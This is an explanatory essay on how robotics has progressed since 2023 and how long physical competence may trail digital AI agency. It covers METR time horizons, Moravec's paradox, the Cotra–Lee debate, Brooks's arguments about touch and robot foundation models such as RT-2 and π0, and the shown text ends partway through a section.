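# Robotics progress since 2023 and how long physical competence will lag digital agency

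## Moravec's paradox and the distance between digital and physical skill

Artificial intelligence has come much further in software than in robotics. In late 2026, AI systems take on programming and research tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while robots still fail at much ordinary housework. Digital agency is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks through software alone. Physical competence is a machine's ability to do useful work on real objects in real places without a human operator. The lag is the time between AI reaching human level on a broad range of digital work and machines reaching it on a broad range of physical work. Estimates of its length differ by decades. The length of the lag matters for employment and economic growth. It also matters for AI safety, because only some of the catastrophes people fear from AI would require machines able to replace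 human labour.

Two results from autumn 2026 give an idea of the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The Californian robot maker Figure said that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

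Both figures are near the 50% mark, so they can be loosely compared. The comparison is loose because nobody has shown that the length of a chore predicts how often a robot fails at it. Chores like these take a person minutes, so the digital horizon is perhaps a few hundred times longer than the physical one.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs an AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

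P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If that slope held for a system with a 27-hour horizon, the system would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about five and a half hours and 99% of tasks that take about eight minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks. The threshold matters a lot for robots, because few households would keep a machine that failed to put the plates away half the time.

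The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system runs by itself. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times come from people with little context, closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. The tasks are self-contained, and software can check whether they were completed successfully.

Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR's suite had few tasks that long. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, and its November update added much longer tasks. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, but by March she thought her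 forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure was slightly above her January guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

Results on messier work are weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times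 Google's.

So part of the gap between software and robots, but apparently not most of it, comes from comparing clean digital tasks with physical tasks in untidy homes. Naam's ratios apply to extrapolations, not to METR's measured 27 hours, but even dividing those 27 hours by 40 would leave about 40 minutes, which is still much longer than it takes to make a bed.

### What Moravec observed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Chess is the usual example. For a machine that beats grandmasters, choosing a move is easier than lifting the piece and setting it down on the right square.

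Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how the world works and how to survive in it. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and said it works only because this older, mostly unconscious machinery supports it. In his view, people find abstract thought difficult because they have not yet mastered it, while seeing and grasping feel effortless because everyone descends from a long line of experts at them. As evidence that reasoning came easily to machines, he praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quotes Moravec on both points but rejects the paradox.

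### The vocabulary of robot learning

Suppose someone asks a robot to move the clean mugs from a dishwasher to a cupboard. The robot's *policy* is the learned function that, many times a second, turns the instruction and what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, perhaps fingertip pressure) into motor commands. *Manipulation* means grasping, moving, inserting, folding or otherwise changing objects. It includes gripping a mug, lifting it from the rack and setting it on the shelf, but not crossing the kitchen.

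*Teleoperation* is when a person steers a robot's arms from a distance, using a headset or hand controllers. Companies use it to get work done and to record examples for training a policy, so a video of a robot emptying a dishwasher proves little until the company discloses whether anyone was steering. An *embodiment* is a particular robot body, with its own joints, hands and sensors. A policy trained to pick up mugs with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled base does not automatically work on a humanoid with five-fingered hands.

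In a *zero-shot* test, the robot works in a kitchen or handles mugs for which the engineers collected no training data. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the policy may have practised on thousands of other mugs in other kitchens.

### Backflips and door handles

The same reversal appears within robotics. Robots did backflips on video long before they could reliably open doors. At a conference in December 2025, Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robot-software company Skild AI, and his investor Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia Capital agreed that a backflip is easier to program than climbing stairs (Lichtenberg, *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, 2026). Pathak also played a video of a Skild robot skipping down a sidewalk and commented that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Gordon, *Backflips are easy, stairs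 are hard*, 2025).

A backflip is mainly a problem of controlling the robot's own body. Engineers know the mass of every limb and the strength of every motor. Once the feet leave the floor, gravity fixes the path of the centre of mass, and angular momentum stays constant, so the robot can change its rate of spin only by tucking in or extending its limbs. It touches only a flat floor, at take-off and at landing. A simulator can reproduce this fairly well, so a policy can practise in thousands of simulated copies at once and fall over millions of times without breaking anything. Engineers vary the simulated masses and friction between attempts so that the policy still works when the real robot differs a little from the model.

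To open a door, a robot has to locate the handle with its cameras, and an error of a centimetre can make it miss the grasp. When its fingers touch the handle, the force on them jumps from zero to a high level within milliseconds. The grip depends on friction, which a camera cannot see directly. The handle might be a lever or a knob, stiff or loose, and once it turns, the hand has to follow the door's arc or the arm will strain against the hinge. Cloth is harder to handle because a towel can lie in any number of shapes. Simulators reproduce contact and soft materials less faithfully than they reproduce a body in flight, and someone has to supply the variety of handles and towels found in real houses.

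Pathak's explanation also covers stairs, even though climbing them needs no hands. A person who walks upstairs or picks up a bottle uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement, which a robot performing a flip on a flat floor hardly needs to do. The distinction is therefore between movements that a robot can work out largely from knowledge of itself and movements that depend on what it encounters. Pathak and Zhan have a stake in this explanation, since Skild develops the general-purpose software that they describe as the missing piece. Even so, Zhan is right to warn that viral videos show neither how the developers trained the robot nor whether it can work in an uncontrolled place.

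### Epoch AI's account

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for Epoch AI, tries to fill a gap in Moravec's explanation. A skill's age alone cannot make it hard to reproduce, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil compares the storage capacity of the brain with that of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. If each counts as one eight-bit parameter of a neural network, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, although two bits per base pair would give 750. By either estimate, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strengths of the brain's connections. Erdil calls this the genome information bottleneck. The genome can encode the brain's general architecture, its learning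 procedure and some instincts, but the brain has to learn the rest within a lifetime.

Moravec held that the brain's sensory and motor regions store a billion years of experience. On Erdil's account, there is nowhere to store it, and evolution instead passed on a very good way of acquiring such experience quickly.

Erdil then estimates how much computation the brain does. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he treats each firing as roughly one multiply-and-add. That gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A person lives about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so "training" a brain takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations in total. Leading AI systems already matched or exceeded that in 2024, and they learned from far more data than any human sees. If their algorithms had been as efficient as the brain's, they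 would have been superhuman at everything. They were not, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some things.

Erdil argues that natural selection has refined a skill well only if the skill is old and mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age matters because selection works slowly. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it while the rest of its species is bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for selection to have refined it much.

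Erdil also explains why the pattern surprises people. Individuals vary little in skills that evolution has selected for over a long time, and people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the typical one. Walking across a room looks easy because hardly anyone stands out at it, while a great mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one. The gap between the median and the best, at equal training time, is therefore a rough guide to what AI will automate first. One commenter objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than nearly everyone else. Another replied that these sports are not old skills and suggested the marathon, which the best runners finish in about two hours and an ordinary person could walk in about nine. That is a ratio of only 4.5, whereas a similar amount of extra time would not let a novice beat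 a chess champion.

On this basis, Erdil predicted early automation for software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. Working in person would not by itself protect teachers and pharmacists, whose jobs demand little dexterity. Erdil calls the account speculative and concedes that extra evolutionary time helps only if selection had not already reached the best design early on. Software did go first, but that was already a fairly safe prediction by December 2024.

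If the brain's advantage is that it learns efficiently, a machine with worse algorithms may be able to compensate with more data. Erdil expects better datasets, along with some improvement in algorithms, to do this for skills that evolution has optimised about as little as language, but makes no such forecast for perception and movement. Robots have no store of recorded physical interaction comparable to the text on the internet. The length of the lag depends partly on whether companies can build one and how fast, which can't be inferred from evolutionary history.

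### The objection that nobody tested it

In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic criticism that no one has tested the paradox empirically. A proper test would rate a sample of tasks by difficulty for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. The result would depend on which tasks were sampled. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers automate them routinely. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers mostly don't work on them. Attention goes to the remaining two groups, tasks like soccer that people manage but machines don't yet, and tasks like web search, where machines add a lot to what people can do. Selecting only those two groups produces a strong negative correlation between the ratings.

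*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also disputes the evolutionary explanation. The STRIPS planner and its successors reasoned well only in narrow domains with fully specified rules. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which proponents of the paradox themselves count as hard for machines. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without the abilities that evolved earlier.

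A practical complaint about the paradox is that it has misled people in two ways. Some are alarmed that AI will soon outclass humans at running companies or governments because they believe reasoning is easy for machines, while the belief that robotics is hard gives people false comfort that they need not prepare for it. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they needed suitable chips, which came later.

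The evidence from late 2026 on this critique is mixed. Time horizons on software tasks have kept growing exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of machine reasoning. But the essay also proposes that AI improves where something can check its answers. METR's November results fit that proposal well, with strong gains on checkable tasks and weak performance on judgment.

Defenders of the paradox reply that Moravec never ranked all tasks by difficulty. He compared tests and board games with perception and movement, so writing hit songs and deciphering lost scripts have no bearing on his claim. Some add that the contrast is about information, since about 32 bytes can describe a chess position, while exabytes would not capture the full physical state of a flower. The reply seems right as a reading of the 1988 passage, and it answers much of the argument from selection.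 It is less convincing on vision, because perception was half of what Moravec said machines lacked. It also reduces the paradox to a claim that machines are bad at handling objects, which, even with a good explanation, gives no indication of when that will change.

The closest thing to a cross-domain test is METR's July 2025 comparison, which measured existing benchmarks by how long their tasks take people. Models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one such benchmark, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures it sampled, often after a sound plan. This is a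 small-scale version of Moravec's contrast that doesn't involve a robot. METR doubted that clicking explained everything, because models did about as badly on WebArena, which gives them the web page as text.

Driving was the only physical skill with a reported trend, and it improved more slowly than the others. The distance Tesla's self-driving software covered between human interventions doubled about 0.6 times a year, according to data from volunteers' reports and tracking apps. METR thought Tesla's rival Waymo was probably far ahead.

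Robots could follow either pattern. If manipulation develops like computer use, physical skill will trail digital skill by a few years and then improve just as fast. If it develops like Tesla's driving, the gap will widen. At the rate METR measured in November, software horizons double more than three times a year, and they would pull ahead by a further factor of six or seven each year.

### Robot learning at the start of 2023

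At the start of 2023, most working robots still repeated motions that engineers had programmed for one job. Learned policies existed mainly in laboratories, where each typically controlled one type of robot and handled a narrow set of tasks in familiar surroundings. For one of the largest efforts, Google's RT-1 from December 2022, developers spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 teleoperated demonstrations on 13 robots, mostly of picking up and putting down objects and opening drawers in office kitchens. Nearly three years later, Gordon reports, Zhan still said robotics firms were held back by robots "only built for specific things".

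## The case that physical competence will lag by decades

Robots have improved a lot since 2023, but some well-informed people still expect them to trail software for decades. They include Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots for years, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. Brooks's current firm makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

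In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed about when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and enlarge their own population without human labour. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was fifty years. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs within decades.

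Some of their arguments are about when the first robot will be able to do most manual work, and others are about when there will be millions of such robots that people can afford to run. By a strict definition the lag ends with the first capable robot, but one robot replaces almost no workers. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that it takes ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, more than twenty for hardware to spread, and more than fifty for the structure of an economy to change. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he hopes that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040. He therefore expects much of the delay to come after dexterous hands are available.

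### Touch

Humanoid companies promise a robot that can take over a person's job without anyone changing the job. That requires human-level manipulation, which many of them hope to get by training a large network on many recordings, as others did for speech, images and language. Brooks objects that those successes depended on a lot of engineering done before any learning. Speech systems cut sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks begin with layers modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and language models start by breaking text into tokens. In all three cases people already knew how to capture the signal, store it and replay it to someone else, but Brooks wrote that they did not know how to do this for touch.

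The human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and needs about four times as long. Figure and Tesla had chosen videos of people's hands as training material, but such videos don't record what the fingertips feel.

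A manipulation researcher who commented under the essay agreed with Brooks about humanoids but drew the opposite conclusion from the match videos. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet within about 20 seconds she found a method that worked without it. His own group's soft robot hands manipulate objects robustly with no sensing at all.

Better evidence came within three months, when the robotics company Physical Intelligence completed ten of fifteen household tasks that Brooks had cited as examples of what humanoids would have to master. The tasks, which included using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, came from a list by Benjie Holson, then Brooks's colleague. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the company's robots had no force sensing. A camera near the fingers records how the rubber pads and the bread deform, and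 the policy infers the force from the images. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with separate training for each task. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, according to Understanding AI (2026). Brooks had told a reader that the current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks, "Period". That now looks wrong for using a key in a lock, but it may still be right for finding keys at the bottom of a bag, where a camera can see nothing.

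The claim that nobody can record touch is also out of date. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,983 hours of touch recordings, two-thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. The team placed the readings of three kinds of sensor on a common map of the fingertip and trained a network to predict the features of hidden readings from the visible ones. Adding this network to four existing policies raised their success rates by 14 to 26 percentage points on 26 real-world two-armed tasks. Feeding the same policies raw touch signals gave at most about half that gain. Brooks seems to have been right that touch needs a well-designed front end, but this team has now built one.

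For *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people handling objects in gloves with 880 sensing points each. Training a robot on these recordings before the usual robot demonstrations raised its average success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%, with 20 trials per task. The robot had touch sensors with and without the added training, so the improvement came from the human recordings. The test covered only one robot, which still failed more than 40% of the time with the added training.

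A robot may not need live touch if its training included touch. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, success was 61.5% with vision alone, 79.5% with live touch, and 77.5% for a vision-only policy trained to imitate the touch-equipped one. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch helped most in contact-heavy tasks without a close-up camera view. This fits Holson's explanation, though the experiment used only one robot and one training run.

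None of these sensors matches a fingertip. Li and colleagues' gloves measure pressure straight into the skin but not sideways pull, and one of the gloves Han and colleagues used has nine sensing points per fingertip. But the argument from touch was about whether the first dexterous robot could learn at all, and on that question it has become much weaker in a year.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

Cotra asked whether humanoids are of little use today because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains", and she leaned towards brains. If she is right, better AI would make existing machines useful at once, and the remaining question would be how many to build. Lee thought the bodies were inadequate too, especially the hands.

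Roboticists are divided as well. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026) that the hardware is exceptional and that anyone who blames it is "making excuses". His evidence is that today's robots become very capable when a person controls them remotely. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said that any useful autonomous humanoid will need to control more than position.

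Kuindersma points to the difficulty of controlling force. A robot writing on a whiteboard should behave as though a soft spring pushed the pen into the board and a stiff one held it in position along the surface. Engineers have known how to program this for more than 40 years, but they need to know a lot about the task beforehand. Current learned policies mostly move the arm from pose to pose, so a stiff, heavy arm that is slightly off target presses much too hard unless it moves slowly. This is one reason robots handle things so slowly. Fixing it will take software as well as better hands and sensors, so neither software nor hardware alone answers Cotra's question.

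In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, goes further than Cotra and denies that hardware is the bottleneck. He points out that crude hands can do skilled work when something competent controls them. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Operators have used remote manipulators since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery.

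This is good evidence that a robot doesn't need a human hand, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs. Many people with a hook also have a natural hand, and they can feel the cable's pull through the harness. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. In both cases the controller was also a human brain, with the perception and movement skills that Moravec thought would be hardest for machines. If robots are limited by their brains rather than their hands, that could still take a long time to fix.

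Brooks had already answered a similar argument from a reader, who mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. He replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. He added that many people with no arms live great lives but can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the jobs, and that humanoid companies say no restructuring will be needed. Binder expects restructuring, and would mount the tool directly on the robot's arm so that no fingers have to grip it. Lee concedes much of this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people gave the world's machines "bigger knobs or something".

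Brooks's argument therefore counts against humanoids in unchanged workplaces, and much less against robots in workplaces built for them. But someone has to rebuild those workplaces, which slows the spread to millions of robots even if it doesn't delay the first.

### Cost, wear and repair

Teleoperation also provides little evidence of how long a robot can keep working. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that let a person steer a humanoid's whole body. The control worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, according to Understanding AI.

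Lee puts more weight on durability than on hands. He contrasts the human body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate once good bodies existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said repairability does not improve in the same predictable way. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

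Whether that is true depends on how much repairs cost. Binder supposes a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, which would pay for itself in six weeks. The robot would earn about $5,000 a week, so its owner could tolerate weekly breakdowns if each cost less than that, including lost time. A robot working at a tenth to a quarter of human speed, the pace of Physical Intelligence's robots on most of Holson's tasks, would earn only about $500 to $1,250 a week. Lee's objection is strong for robots as slow as today's but would weaken quickly if they got faster.

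Brooks doubts that falling prices will solve the problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real payloads might become four times cheaper, with nothing like the exponential gains of computing. Binder's argument doesn't depend on such gains, because in his model of a fully automated economy, robots and chips are such a small share of output that making them ten times more expensive hardly slows growth. That answers Lee for an economy that already runs on robots, but price still matters to a warehouse manager deciding whether to buy one.

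Some faults take time to appear however good the AI is. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries totes in warehouses, found that after a long time in the field, a few robots fell over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and crouching eventually pulled a cable loose. AI might have diagnosed the fault faster, but the robots had to take thousands of steps before there was anything to diagnose. Such wear matters to a company that wants to run a hundred thousand robots, though it would not stop anyone from building one capable robot.

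### The last percent

Lee's third worry is that it is hard to forecast how long a mostly reliable system will take to become reliable. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Measuring such rates is the easier part. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, a company needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. When Understanding AI's reporter saw a pharmacy-warehouse robot from the Chinese company Galbot in May 2026, it took around 40 seconds per item. At that speed it could make 30,000 attempts in two weeks, but they would all involve boxes on one set of shelves. In homes, the rare failures come from odd combinations of objects, lighting and people, and fixing one may not prevent the next. Holson says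 each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

Cotra expects generally competent systems to handle surprises as people do, by looking things up, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Developers of such a system wouldn't need to foresee every case. This reply is reasonable when a robot meets an unfamiliar valve and has time to experiment, but less convincing when the first bad attempt can break a glass or end in a fall on the stairs.

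Companies can also deploy robots that haven't reached the last percent by having people step in when needed. A business that uses Physical Intelligence's models reports higher success rates with each generation and less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". The last percent may therefore delay removing people for much longer than it delays selling robots.

### The work left over

Lee expects this mixture of people and machines to persist because it is cheap. He argues that for most tasks, a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, as long as someone carries the box of parts over to it. Such a robot costs less than a humanoid, lasts longer and is easier to repair. A humanoid that could do everything would then be competing for the remaining 10%, which is a poor reason to develop one. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports that engineers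 similarly tend to give a robot one job in a clearly defined space, because homes and building sites vary too much.

Cotra thinks physical automation will follow the same course as software. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, and later one kind of training on very broad data produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks in the same way.

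Binder argues that the tasks left to people would not hold production back much. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can all move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job. By Binder's arithmetic, Lee's own estimate would let output grow 20-fold to 100-fold, transforming the economy while people remained essential to it.

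Lee's best reply concerns the arithmetic's assumption that the released workers can be where the work is. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. One worker might look after a hundred robots in a large warehouse, but a remote site with three machines still needs someone nearby, so the number of people required depends on the number of sites as well as the amount of work. Cotra wondered whether a few thousand people, directed by AI through earpieces, might be enough to sustain a large AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

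New factories can be built where robots work well, and Binder's economy consists largely of new factories. Existing cables, pipes and crawl spaces are harder to rearrange. Until robots are cheap enough to leave idle at every remote site, this problem is a serious obstacle to doing without people altogether, though it doesn't affect when the first capable robot arrives.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

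Lee's last argument is a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. An AI that had read everything ever published would still lack that knowledge.

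Cotra replied that companies will train AI on these skills because replacing the workers is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out for themselves whatever nobody taught them. Lee doubted that replacing the workers would be profitable, saying that chip factories have presumably automated most routine tasks already and keep people to fix the machines. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that helps TSMC build and staff new factories faster is worth a great deal.

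The thought experiment also removes the experts all at once. In ordinary automation they would still be working while the AI learned, so it could watch them, question them and record what they do. Even manual skill is becoming recordable, and Li and colleagues' gloves can record it for tightening screws and pipetting liquids. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much bigger problem for an AI that suddenly lost human help than for companies replacing workers over ten or twenty years.

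Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip factories depend on thousands of upstream products, and that nobody has much incentive to train an AI on the details of many of them. The profit argument doesn't cover those products. Cotra's answer was "a heavy dose of general-purpose robotics", with machines that can learn an unfamiliar job while doing it. For these products, then, her argument depends on the same versatile robot that Lee thinks is decades away.

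## The case that learning from data will close the gap

Physical Intelligence, Figure, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA are all trying to build the versatile robot that Lee thinks is decades away, using much the same method that produced language models. Language model developers trained one large network on very broad text (pretraining), then adapted it to particular uses with much less, carefully chosen data (fine-tuning). Robotics developers likewise train a policy, called a robot foundation model, on broad data from many tasks, and often many robots, before adapting it to particular jobs.

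Physical Intelligence (2026) compares a robotics start-up with a developer making an app that understands language, who can send requests to an existing model. "Robotics is not like this, yet," the company writes. In *Project Go-Big*, which announced a plan to film people at home, Figure blames a missing dataset. Image recognition had ImageNet and language had Wikipedia, but there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors".

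*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Physical Intelligence, gives two reasons to expect broad training to help. A general policy can use data from other tasks, other robots and even sources without robots, so no single task has to supply all its own training data. Varied data also includes mistakes and recoveries, which rarely appear in a set of perfect demonstrations.

The analogy's obvious weakness is the lack of a dataset, because someone has to record every hour of robot experience. Much of the work since 2023 has aimed to need less of that experience or to find a substitute for it.

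### Motor commands as text

Google DeepMind's first substitute was web data. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with a vision-language network that had learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They trained it to output motor commands as well, and called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

Such a network breaks an image into patches and a sentence into pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and predicts its answer one token at a time. RT-2 received a camera image and a question such as what the robot should do to pick up a can. It answered with eight whole numbers: one controlled whether to end the attempt, three gave the hand's movement in space, three its rotation and one the opening of the gripper. The team divided the range of every quantity except the stop signal into 256 equal bins. In one example,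 the instruction was "I'm hungry", the network's plan was to pick up a chocolate bar, and the action was 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.

Software converted the numbers back into a small movement, the arm made it, the camera took another picture and the cycle repeated. If the hand's range in one direction were 20 centimetres per step, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide.

Training raised the probability of the correct next token, as it does for a language model. The robot data came from the RT-1 demonstrations in Google's office kitchens. The team mixed in the original web data so that the network would retain its earlier learning. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, but about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places. On instructions that needed knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3, the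 best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. A version with 5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and no web pretraining did very poorly, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the web data.

The web data did not teach the robot any new motions. RT-2 could infer that a strawberry belonged in the bowl with the other fruit, but it could only pick things up and put them down in ways that appeared in the robot data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud and issued one to three commands a second, too slow to react to a mug sliding out of the gripper.

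### Pooling data from many robots

If the motions had to come from robots, the next step was to use more robots. In 2023 many laboratories combined their recordings in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 robots. OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters released in 2024, learned from this dataset, and anyone could download the model.

Robots with different bodies need different commands, so pooling their data takes some preparation. For π0, Black and colleagues represented every robot's action as 18 numbers, enough for two arms with six joints each, two grippers, a moving base and an adjustable torso. For simpler robots, they filled the unused places with zeros. To keep large datasets from dominating small ones, they weighted each combination of robot and task by n^0.43, where n is its number of examples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counted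 about seven times as much.

Two datasets may describe the same movement differently. For *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,844 hours of demonstrations from eight public sources, about 70% of it simulated. They expressed every hand position relative to the camera, so they had to work out where the camera was when a recording didn't include its position. Mixing camera-based and robot-based coordinates made the trained policy worse. They also had to remove corrupted frames, wrong instructions and long stretches in which the robot did nothing.

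Pooling robot data did little for dexterity at first. Most of the shared recordings showed robots moving objects or opening drawers, often at only 2 to 10 commands a second. Black and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and Octo, two models trained on pooled data, on new tasks such as stacking bowls and putting a container in a microwave. Both did worse than smaller policies trained from scratch on each task. At that point, someone who wanted one robot to do one delicate job had little reason to use a foundation model.

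### Action chunks and flow matching

π0, from October 2024, was meant to handle delicate and fast movements. It kept a vision-language network, of 3 billion parameters, but no longer wrote actions as text. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", read the larger network's internal representation of the images and instruction and produced the next 50 actions together. At 50 commands a second, this *action chunk* covers one second of movement.

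The basic aim was still to imitate the demonstrations. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, which describes a 2026 successor to π0, write the objective in a form that, slightly simplified, is:

maximise over θ: E_D [ log π_θ(A | o, C) ]

θ is the network's weights, and π_θ is the policy with those weights. A is the chunk of actions the demonstrator took, o is what the robot observed (camera images and joint positions), and C is the prompt, in the simplest case just the instruction. E_D is the average over the dataset D. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible under the policy.

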